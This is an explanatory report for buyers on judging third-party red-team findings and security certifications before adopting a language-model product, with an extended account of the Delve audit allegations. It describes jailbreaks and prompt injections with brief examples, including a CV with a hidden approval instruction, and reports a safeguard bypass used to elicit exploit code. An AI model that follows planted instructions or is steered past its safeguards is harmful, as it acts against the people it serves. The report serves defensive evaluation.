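# Using third-party red-team findings to decide whether to adopt a language model

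## What a red-team finding is and what the buyer has to decide

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies buy products that run on these models to answer customers, summarise documents and, increasingly, take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. Red teaming means deliberately attacking such a system to find out how it fails. The practice is older than AI and began with armies and computer security firms. Developers now red-team their own models, governments have set up institutes to do it, and a small industry sells it as a service. Much of what these testers find reaches companies that are considering a purchase, which then have to decide whether to buy, decline, or choose something in between.

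Definitions of red teaming vary. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party safety and security evaluation, which excludes a developer's attacks on its own model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the more common, wider sense, in which a red team is a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or ways to misuse a system, whoever employs them. A third party is a tester that neither built the system nor is buying it. The vendor may still pay that tester, so a buyer can't tell who paid for a report from the words "third-party" on its cover.

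### How a model reaches the buyer

Deploying a language model usually involves three companies. A model developer, such as Anthropic or Google, trains the model. A software vendor rents access to it, often through a cloud platform, and adds instructions, filters, data connections, and tools the model can use. The buyer connects the product to its own mailboxes, files and accounts. The deployed system is the model plus all these additions, and normally neither the developer nor the vendor has seen all of it.

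Suppose an insurer is considering a claims assistant that reads incoming email, looks up policy files and can pay out up to $2,000. The model's developer knows nothing about policy files. The vendor knows its product but not how the insurer's mailbox sorts email from strangers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap across the economy, where companies that adopt AI need tests in their own setting but rarely have the information from the developer that those tests require.

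A finding about one layer therefore may not hold for the next. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit each finding to the version, components, connections and uses they examined, and reassess when any of these changes. A model's name can also be misleading, because a company that buys "Claude Fable 5.1" is buying two models and the filter that chooses between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's description of a model and its tests) reports a prompt-injection test in which the filter sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tasks, it sent roughly half.

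### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a school gives pupils a tutoring assistant that may offer hints but not finished answers. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the full solution to question 4 aloud, and the assistant writes it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, to make it act against the people it works for. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. Anthropic points out that such attacks scale well, because one e-mail sent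 to a thousand inboxes can affect every assistant that summarises it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by the attacker's goal, and notes that the jailbreaker is typically the user. It also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the application's own instructions. The pupil's play could be classed as one, so testers' labels will overlap. It is more useful for the buyer to ask who wrote the hostile text and where the model encountered it. Anyone with an e-mail address can write to the insurer's claims assistant, so prompt injection matters more there than jailbreaking by staff.

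David C thinks the vendor probably can't simply fix the flaw, because of how language models process text. In SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, programmers can force the database to treat the form's contents only as data. A language model has no such division. It receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy and tells those who own the risk to expect some of it to remain whatever product they buy.

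Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop harmful behaviour, including the model's training, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors that look for patterns of abuse afterwards. Anthropic describes two layers in its own products, one that inspects material before the model acts on it and one that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. An attacker has to get past both. A filter that catches requests for help with cyberattacks does nothing about a forged repair estimate, so a buyer who reads that a model has "strong safeguards" still has to find out which harms they are meant to stop.

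### A failure, or a rate of failure

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of red teaming that readers easily confuse. Testers may use it as an existence proof, to show that a particular failure can happen, or as a measurement, usually of an attack success rate.

A judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether each attack worked. The attack success rate is then the share of attack goals that the attackers achieved, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that goals and attacks are different things. If attackers try ten times at each of twenty goals and succeed exactly once at each, only 20 of the 200 tries worked, but the attack success rate is 100% if one success per goal is enough. Any rate should therefore be reported with the number of tries. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic published for Fable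 5.1, attackers had a 0.1% chance of success with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that an existence proof can have large consequences on its own. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored customers' access on July 1.

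The Amazon report established that the bypass existed. How much harm it could do was a separate matter, and Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, went on to test it: weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could produce the one exploit. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That last figure is a measurement, but of one known technique, and it does not carry over to the next one somebody invents. (For a buyer there is a plainer lesson too. A finding about somebody else's use of a model can take the buyer's own service away for nearly three weeks.)

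One reproduced failure is enough to refute a vendor's claim that it cannot happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens. A failure rate does, but only for the attacks the testers chose, the tries they allowed and the system they tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against reading a rate of zero as "safe", because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and because results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) goes further, arguing that a test that finds no failures limits the failure rate only on inputs like those in the test. It sets no limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think that real inputs resemble the test inputs.

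Still, a clean result can be strong evidence, and Kaur calculates when. Suppose the buyer worries that a system fails on one prompt in 100 but would accept a rate of one in 200. A run of 520 independent prompts without a failure shifts the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor of about fourteen. A run with one failure would still favour the acceptable rate, because a system with the worse rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a run with one failure shifts them by about 1.5 towards the worse rate. So the buyer has to know how rare a failure could be and still do harm before deciding how much weight to give a clean result.

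The insurer is in this position. The vendor has supplied a report in which an outside tester made 300 prompt-injection attempts and none succeeded. This measurement is real evidence, but even if the attempts were independent, they could not rule out a success rate of just under one in a hundred.

### Where findings come from

| Source | Who chooses the scope | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | The developer | The developer |
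| Government institute | The institute, within the access the developer grants | Taxpayers; developers may contribute staff and computing |
| Public leaderboard | The organisation that runs it | That organisation and its funders |
| Certifier's test | The certifier sets the criteria; the vendor picks the product | Usually the vendor |
| Outside test for the vendor | The vendor, with the tester | The vendor |
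| Outside test for the buyer | The buyer, with the tester | The buyer |

System cards are the easiest findings to get and often the most detailed, but they mix in-house and outside tests. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 tests itself, while the prompt-injection figures above come from Gray Swan, a security company that built its benchmark with the British and American government institutes and several developers. Kalkar and colleagues find that even when outsiders are involved, developers still largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims and supplement its expertise. That use is sensible, but it serves the developer's decision to release a model, which is different from an insurer's decision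 about whether to let the model pay claims.

Government institutes are more independent and have their own priorities. OpenAI describes how the UK AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. An insurer can learn something from this kind of work about how seriously a developer takes testing, but almost nothing about forged invoices. The institutes also consider commercial adopters. NAAIMES (2026), a network of such institutes, has written guidance for third-party evaluators because it expects businesses and governments to need such evaluators when deciding how to adopt AI.

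Leaderboards make comparison easier because one body gives every model the same test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These harms, too, are quite different from the ones that concern the insurer. Some certifiers now test finished AI agents and issue a certificate, which is closer to what the insurer needs.

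A test that the buyer commissions on its own configuration comes closest to the buyer's own use, provided the buyer picks a competent tester. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, wrote *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) to help buyers tell serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide's good signs are reproducible attacks over several turns of conversation, original findings and human checks of severe results. Its bad signs are stock lists of jailbreaks, promises of complete coverage, and testing that looks only at the model's text and ignores its actions. The last of these would be the costly one for the insurer, because the tester could miss a payment that went out even though the model's reply politely refused it.

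### The possible decisions, and who takes them

*A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a newsletter article about government buying, lists four outcomes for a system under review: accepted, constrained, retested or rejected. Companies commonly use a fifth, the pilot. For the insurer, the five outcomes would look like this.

- Adopt. The assistant goes live as the vendor offers it, with its power to pay.
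- Adopt with conditions. A claims handler might approve every payment. A stricter condition follows from a rule that David C passes on: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger who e-mails an insurer cannot issue payments, so neither could the assistant while reading the e-mail. This is sound security and would remove much of the reason for buying the product.
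- Pilot. The assistant handles a small share of claims under a lower payment limit, with staff checking each one, until a fixed date. A pilot is good at revealing ordinary mistakes. It is poor evidence about attacks, because attackers may not turn up during those weeks.
- Ask for more testing. The tester might repeat the attacks on the insurer's own configuration, with the payment tool connected to a dummy account.
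- Refuse. David C accepts this outcome openly: where a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool. The insurer could refuse the assistant and still think well of the model inside it.

Several people share the decision. Help Net Security lists chief information security officers, security architects, governance teams and procurement leaders as the readers of the OWASP guide. In a typical company, the security team interprets the findings and describes what could go wrong. Lawyers look at liability and personal data. Procurement deals with the vendor and has the most leverage to get a full test report, at least until the contract is signed. They don't need a new committee for this. Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing belongs inside existing software testing, and that a parallel process wastes time and money.

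The business owner, here the head of claims, wants the product and will answer for the losses, so she is the natural person to accept, by name, the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the insurer's own controls. A security team can advise against a purchase or block it, but it should not become responsible by default for a risk that another department chose to take.

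## How security certificates enter a purchase

Companies relied on outside security assessments long before they could buy a language model. When a supplier will hold customers' data, the buyer's security team asks for evidence of an independent assessment, reviews it, and tells procurement whether to sign. The evidence is usually an attestation, a signed statement by an assessor about how a named system measured against stated criteria at a stated time. A certificate is an attestation that states only that the system passed, usually with an end date.

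Suppose the insurer sends its standard request to the vendor of the claims assistant. Along with the red-team report, the vendor returns a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which business buyers see routinely. The table compares these two with three other schemes and a public series of product tests.

| Scheme | What the buyer receives | What the buyer must still judge | What a pass leaves open |
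|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A long report: an accountant's opinion, the vendor's description of its system, tests of each control | Whether the failures in the report matter, and whether the buyer does its own part | Whether the vendor's chosen controls would stop a capable attacker |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certificate of a page or two | Whether the scope includes the product, and who checks the certifier | How any one product holds up under attack |
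| PCI DSS | A signed attestation of compliance | Which requirements fall to the buyer | Harm that involves no card data |
| Common Criteria | A certificate, the vendor's security target and a summary of the evaluation | Whether the target's assumptions fit the buyer's setting | Threats that the target omits |
| FedRAMP | A package of plans, test results and known weaknesses | Whether this agency can accept the remaining risk | Whether a particular use is wise |
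| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Step-by-step results of simulated attacks | Which results matter, and at what settings | There is no pass |

### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion

SOC 2 is an American scheme in which a firm of certified public accountants examines a service company's controls. A control is any measure that keeps a system in order, such as closing a departing employee's account within a day. The accountants' professional body, the AICPA, publishes the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). An examination can cover a whole company or only one division, function or type of information. A vendor can therefore hold an accurate report that doesn't cover the product it is selling.

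The vendor first describes its system and lists the controls it believes satisfy the criteria. In a Type I examination, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, as of a single date. In a Type II examination, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The illustrative report on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page includes all three parts of a Type II opinion: description, design and operation. Type II is much more useful to a buyer, because a vendor can write a good rule about closing accounts the day before a Type I examination without ever having followed it.

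A Type II report lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. If a control failed in the sample, the auditor records an exception. Suppose the auditor checked 25 people who had left the claims assistant's vendor and found that two still had working accounts a week later. The auditor may still give a clean overall opinion, because that depends only on whether the exceptions are serious enough to defeat the criteria. The insurer is concerned more narrowly with whether those two accounts could open its claims files. It can ask the vendor and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, write a one-day deadline for closing accounts into the contract.

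The opinion also depends on work the vendor doesn't do. In its Type II report, ANS (2025), a British cloud company, asserts that its controls operated effectively from August 2024 to July 2025, provided that complementary controls at its customers and suppliers did too. Customers' controls typically include deciding who may log in and removing people's access when they leave. The vendor's auditor does not check whether the insurer does this. The condition about suppliers matters even more for AI products, since the vendor rents its model from another company. The auditor may leave such a supplier's controls out of a SOC 2 report and assume they work, without examining the model's developer at all.

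Some checks take only minutes. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Company, advises buyers to look first for an opinion signed by an accounting firm, because Linford once came across a vendor that had written its own "SOC 2" without one. A SOC 1 report instead covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Lazzarotti's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), prompted by allegations of fabricated audits, also suggests asking what has changed since the auditor's tests. If a product's model changes several times a year, as some may, nearly everything could have changed.

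The AICPA's draft of new SOC 2 criteria includes points on prompt manipulation, data poisoning and model monitoring, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also consulting on how vendors should describe their systems, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). These changes would help, but an auditor could confirm that a vendor has a control against prompt manipulation even if that control consisted of testing once a year. The buyer would still need the test results to know how often attacks succeed.

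### ISO/IEC 27001: a certificate for a management system

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A company chooses which parts of its organisation the standard will cover, lists the risks there, decides what to do about each, and records the controls it has selected in a Statement of Applicability. A certifier then checks the documents and whether the company follows them. To be certified, the company needs an effective management system that complies with the standard, according to *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification* by DNV, a large certifier. The buyer receives a certificate that names the company and the parts covered but contains no test results.

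Anyone can set up as a certifier, so someone has to check the certifiers. According to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, national accreditation bodies do this, and buyers can look up accredited certificates in a global database, IAF CertSearch. ISO itself only writes the standards, including a separate one, ISO (2020), for the competence and reliability that certifiers must demonstrate. ISO's *How to become a certification body* describes accreditation as "another level of confidence", which means that a certificate can exist without it.

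*Your Vendor's ISO 27001 Certificate Might Not Mean What You Think* (2026), by Thoropass, a company that sells compliance services, lists three things to check: accreditation, validity, and whether the scope includes the service being bought. The insurer can check all three in 15 minutes. If the scope is "operation of the Leeds data centre", even a genuine certificate has almost no bearing on the assistant.

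A company can hold a certificate with the right scope without reducing every risk it has identified. The standard lets it accept a risk, provided that it does so deliberately and the right person approves. A vendor could list prompt injection in its risk register, have a director accept it, and keep its certificate. The insurer would find out only by asking how the vendor had treated that risk.

### PCI DSS: a pass required by contract

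The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects card data through a chain of contracts. Card brands such as Visa and Mastercard impose it on the banks that process card payments. The banks write it into their contracts with merchants, and merchants require it of suppliers that handle card data for them. A large merchant normally has a qualified assessor examine its systems, while many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire themselves. Both processes produce a signed attestation of compliance.

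This leaves the buyer less discretion than the other schemes do. A merchant that falls out of compliance can face penalties and may eventually lose the ability to take cards, so it has reason to avoid a supplier that would make it non-compliant. After a breach, the card brands can charge the bank for fraud and replacement cards. The bank can usually recover the money from the merchant, so the buyer has its own money at stake when it reads the supplier's attestation.

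Hiring a compliant supplier doesn't make a merchant compliant, and the merchant still has to read the supplier's certificate. The standard requires the merchant to record which requirements the supplier meets and which the merchant must meet itself, and to check the supplier's status at least once a year.

PCI DSS also requires penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year and after significant changes. These tests are closer to red teaming than anything ISO/IEC 27001 guarantees, but they concern card data. A fully compliant system could still let the claims assistant send $2,000 by bank transfer in response to a forged e-mail, because the payment might not involve a card number.

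### Common Criteria: graded assurance against a stated target

Governments use the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), to evaluate products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor first writes a security target, a document that defines the product, the threats it is supposed to counter, the functions that counter them, and the assumptions about its operating environment. A government or a group of users can publish a protection profile, a template for such targets, and then buy only products that conform to it. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against the target, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

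Certificates often carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. The level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, though buyers easily mistake it for a grade of how secure the product is. Higher levels do call for tests against stronger attackers. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, and a product at level 2 has to withstand only attackers with "basic" potential. Of the certificates discussed here, these define the attacker's resources most plainly. The rating resembles the attempt budget in a good red-team report, which is the number of tries and the time or money the testers allowed the attacker.

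The assumptions behind a certificate can matter more than its level. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned level 4 against a profile written for a well-managed community of non-hostile users, so the certificate was of limited help to anyone connecting Windows 2000 to the internet. A claims assistant could likewise earn a high level against a target based on the assumption that incoming e-mail is honest. The insurer would have to read the target to find this out, and it can run to a hundred pages.

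### FedRAMP: shared evidence, separate acceptance

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, so that each agency doesn't have to assess a service from scratch. Usually, the provider documents its controls and an independent assessor tests them. The results go into an authorization package with the known weaknesses and a plan for fixing them. The White House budget office (OMB) set the current policy in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, where it calls on FedRAMP to "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers as well as collect them.

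Other agencies can then reuse the package. According to FedRAMP, they must presume the assessment adequate for their own decisions, up to the impact level at which the service is authorized. The levels are low, moderate and high, depending on how much harm a security failure could cause. The presumption lasts only while the provider maintains continuous monitoring. An agency head can still decide that the agency needs additional security requirements.

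The presumption applies only to the evidence, so each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. It issues its own authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the risk, and it must send FedRAMP a copy of the authorization letter (FedRAMP, 2026). One agency may use a cloud service to book meeting rooms and another to store tax records, so it would be odd if the first could accept the risk for the second. A company can divide the work the same way without an official scheme. The insurer's head of claims can rely on someone else's tests, but she still has to accept the risk herself.

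### The MITRE evaluations: attacks without a score

The ATT&CK Evaluations are the closest parallel to published red teaming of language models because, unlike any of these five schemes, they let the public see how rival products fared against the same attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs them on security products, mainly software that monitors a company's computers for intruders. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that real hackers use.

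Vendors enter MITRE's evaluations voluntarily. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's analysts choose a real hacking group and reconstruct its methods, and a red team turns these into an attack on a simulated company. Other specialists work out what a product should detect. According to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, vendors in the 2024 round then had a day to change their settings and try again before MITRE tested whether the products could block attacks. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation a kind of open-book test because MITRE announces the threat in advance.

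MITRE publishes the results for every step, along with totals such as the number of steps each product detected, but it names no winner. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE offshoot that ran the programme, says on its page *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* that readers will find no "scores, rankings, or ratings", and its *Terms of Use* forbid vendors to claim that they "won". This is reasonable because a bank and a hospital may care about different attacks, and a single score would hide the difference.

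Vendors calculated their own scores from the MITRE evaluations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, checked an advertisement in which the security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these and logged another 88 without raising an alarm, so it detected 87% of the smaller steps and raised an alarm for 37%. The claim of 100% can be true only if detecting part of a step counts as detecting all of it.

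In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike (2025) advertised 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives. Its detection chart counts results "after all execution runs were completed", and Trend Micro (2025) labels its 100% as "after configuration change". These are fair disclosures, but a buyer has to know to look for them. The protection figure covers only five attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists seven protection tests, but MITRE dropped one and used another to check for false alarms. A product that fails to stop one attack in ten would still stop all five 59% of the time, if the attacks were independent.

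The false-alarm test was a sensible addition. Forrester recalls that some vendors used to issue thousands of alerts in a single scenario. A product that issues so many is likely to flag any attack, but staff will find it nearly impossible to pick out the real one. In the 2025 test, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity. A language model's filter can similarly score well by blocking almost everything, so a buyer who sees a high rate of blocked attacks should also ask how many ordinary messages the filter blocked.

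Forrester reports that many security staff struggle to interpret MITRE's evaluation results, because there is so much data and MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. Some buyers simply filter out vendors that didn't take part. ESET, which has an interest because it took part in 2025, calls the evaluation a "quality gate" and thinks vendors that stay away can lose major deals.

Several large security vendors stayed out of MITRE's 2025 enterprise evaluation. The evaluation had 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. MITRE (2025) named only 11 for the 2025 round, which imitated a criminal group and a Chinese espionage group. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025. In *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) said the company wanted to put all its resources into its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave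 much the same reason in September. Palo Alto Networks also used its announcement to advertise its 100% results from the two previous rounds.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that taking part demands a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year and that a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part, called the evaluations "vendor theater". Techzine adds that in 2024 some vendors had tuned their products to MITRE's criteria with settings no customer would want.

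An outsider can't tell whether a vendor left because it feared a bad result or because it had better uses for its engineers, but the effect on the published results is easier to see. According to Techzine, two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024. In 2025, after the weaker ones had left, the average was almost 100%. A buyer who looked only at the 2025 results would conclude that nearly every product was excellent and find no result for Microsoft's.

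Palo Alto Networks still takes part in outside tests. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, lists it among the vendors in PIVOT, a series of simulated attacks by the British company SE Labs. The testers follow each attack to its end to see whether a product stopped the attacker or only detected the attack. Analysts from two research firms, Gartner and Forrester, will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes it in January 2027.

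### What certificates do well

Despite these gaps, certificates save a lot of work. Without them, a vendor with five hundred customers might have to answer five hundred slightly different security questionnaires, and each customer would need someone able to judge the answers. With a SOC 2 report, one team of accountants does the testing and every customer reads the same document. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* describes the programme's purpose as saving agencies "money, effort, and time".

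Small buyers gain the most from these audit reports. A brokerage with ten employees could never pay accountants to spend weeks inside a cloud company, and the company wouldn't let them in anyway. But the brokerage can ask for the same report that the company gives its largest customers.

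## Checklist compliance and who pays the auditor

These savings depend on the auditor investigating thoroughly and the buyer reading the report, but the usual arrangement rewards neither. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor. It needs the report to close sales, so it has reason to prefer an auditor who is quick, cheap and unlikely to find much. The auditor has reason to please the vendor because it would like to be hired again next year. The buyer's security team may have forty suppliers to clear and a form with a box for "SOC 2 received", which gives it little reason to read the report.

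Suppose an analyst at the insurer spends a day on the SOC 2 report for the claims assistant and finds a problem. This delays a project that the head of claims wants. If she files the report unread, she delays nothing, and after a breach she can still show that it was on file. This is checklist compliance, in which everyone completes the step that others can see, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

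### Where the auditor's clients come from

In the SOC 2 market, a software company often acts as an intermediary between the vendor and its auditor. Dozens of these companies now sell tools that help vendors prepare for an audit, and some promise compliance within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. The tools save work because auditors can pull records directly from a client's systems instead of sorting through screenshots. But most toolmakers are not accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some maintain networks of accounting firms that can.

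An auditor in such a network depends on the toolmaker as well as the client. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes arrangements that can compromise the auditor's judgement. One toolmaker might supply most of an auditor's clients, set the deadline for each examination, or sell a package with the audit fee already fixed. Some contracts require the auditor to pay the toolmaker for access to the evidence. The profession's code requires the auditor to set its own fee and to turn the work down if it can't stay independent.

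Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are the same apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticizing them, but he said this before the best-known accusation of this kind became public.

Auditors paid by the vendor still have reasons to report accurately. An accountant who signs a false report can lose their licence, and a customer who spots a poor report can reject it. It is also practical for the vendor to pay, because if five hundred customers had to share the bill, each would be tempted to wait for the others.

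The best evidence on how auditors behave when the company they audit doesn't pay them comes from factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of payment. It does show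 that the old arrangement as a whole caused false reports, which no one has shown for security audits.

### The Delve allegations

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023. According to Inc., it raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers.

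In December 2025 a few hundred of those customers received an anonymous e-mail. The sender told them that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to anyone on the internet, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 someone at one of the customers set out the accusation at length in an anonymous post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, supplied invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and sent nearly all its customers to a few audit firms that signed whatever they received.

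The main evidence comes from 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and the rest ISO forms. DeepDelver searched the reports for a clumsy sentence about security software on employees' devices and found it in 493. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes those 493 reports as nearly identical. The count supports only the narrower claim that they share a sentence in the section meant to describe each company. DeepDelver bases the wider claim on further comparisons, in which the reports differed mainly in the customer's name, a short description, two diagrams and a signature.

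The stronger evidence comes from the 259 Type II reports, in which an auditor should have tested whether controls worked over a period. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test how security incidents were handled because there had been none, and all 259 left out the same word in that sentence. All of them also stated that no customer had left and that no important role had changed hands.

DeepDelver concedes that more than 250 companies might all have avoided a breach. It is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for the three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000. So the sentence almost certainly came from a template. These were drafts, though, so the use of a template doesn't settle whether anyone did the testing afterwards.

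Delve denies the central charge. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company issues no audit reports. Delve says it gives customers a draft to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final version. Customers may choose their own auditor. Delve attributes the shared wording to the standards and to templates that auditors provide, and it says the board minutes are starting points that customers are responsible for correcting. It does not specifically explain the 259 identical test results.

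Much of the dispute therefore depends on what happened between draft and signature. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports that customers had published and found no difference except the auditor's signature. This is serious evidence about those reports, but the files alone can't show whether an auditor did any work on the hundreds of others.

Delve's chief executive told customers in December that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and Delve agrees that it supplied drafts and templates. In a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience, admitted that the company had fallen "short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and offered free new audits. He said that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had halted automation that touched the audit process.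 He also accused the anonymous writer of buying Delve's service under false pretences to steal data. That accusation, even if true, does not affect how many of the files contain a given sentence.

By DeepDelver's account, Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000, with an ISO certificate and a penetration test included, once the company mentioned a competitor. Quite a few large customers never opened the report. Others caught the problem just by asking to see the penetration test, which had never taken place, and the company lost several deals as a result.

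### What the profession and the courts have done

The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises action against any member who failed to follow professional standards and refers unlicensed practitioners to the state boards that regulate accountants. The notice contains no finding against anyone.

The AICPA has also changed how accountants check one another. Firms in its programme undergo a peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who looks at one SOC 2 file can't tell whether the firm has copied it. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance issued in May 2026 for reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines. They may compare several files, often about five. If the risk assessments,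 sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet the standards. The change is sensible, but a firm reviewed last year may not face the comparison until 2028.

Delve has lost its place at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

Delve is also a defendant in a class action in a federal court in Texas. The case concerns LiteLLM, open-source software that many developers use to connect their programs to language models. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two poisoned versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was among the victims. ComplianceHub reports that the plaintiffs sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker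 and Delve in an amended complaint of 5 April 2026. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO certificate through Delve, and the plaintiffs allege that both were based on fabricated evidence.

When ComplianceHub wrote in April of that year, no court had found any of the defendants liable, and in May Chio still described the allegations against Delve as unproven. The plaintiffs still have much to prove. Mercor was never Delve's customer, and even if LiteLLM's documents were worthless, an honest audit might not have stopped the theft of those credentials.

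### Whether certified companies are safer

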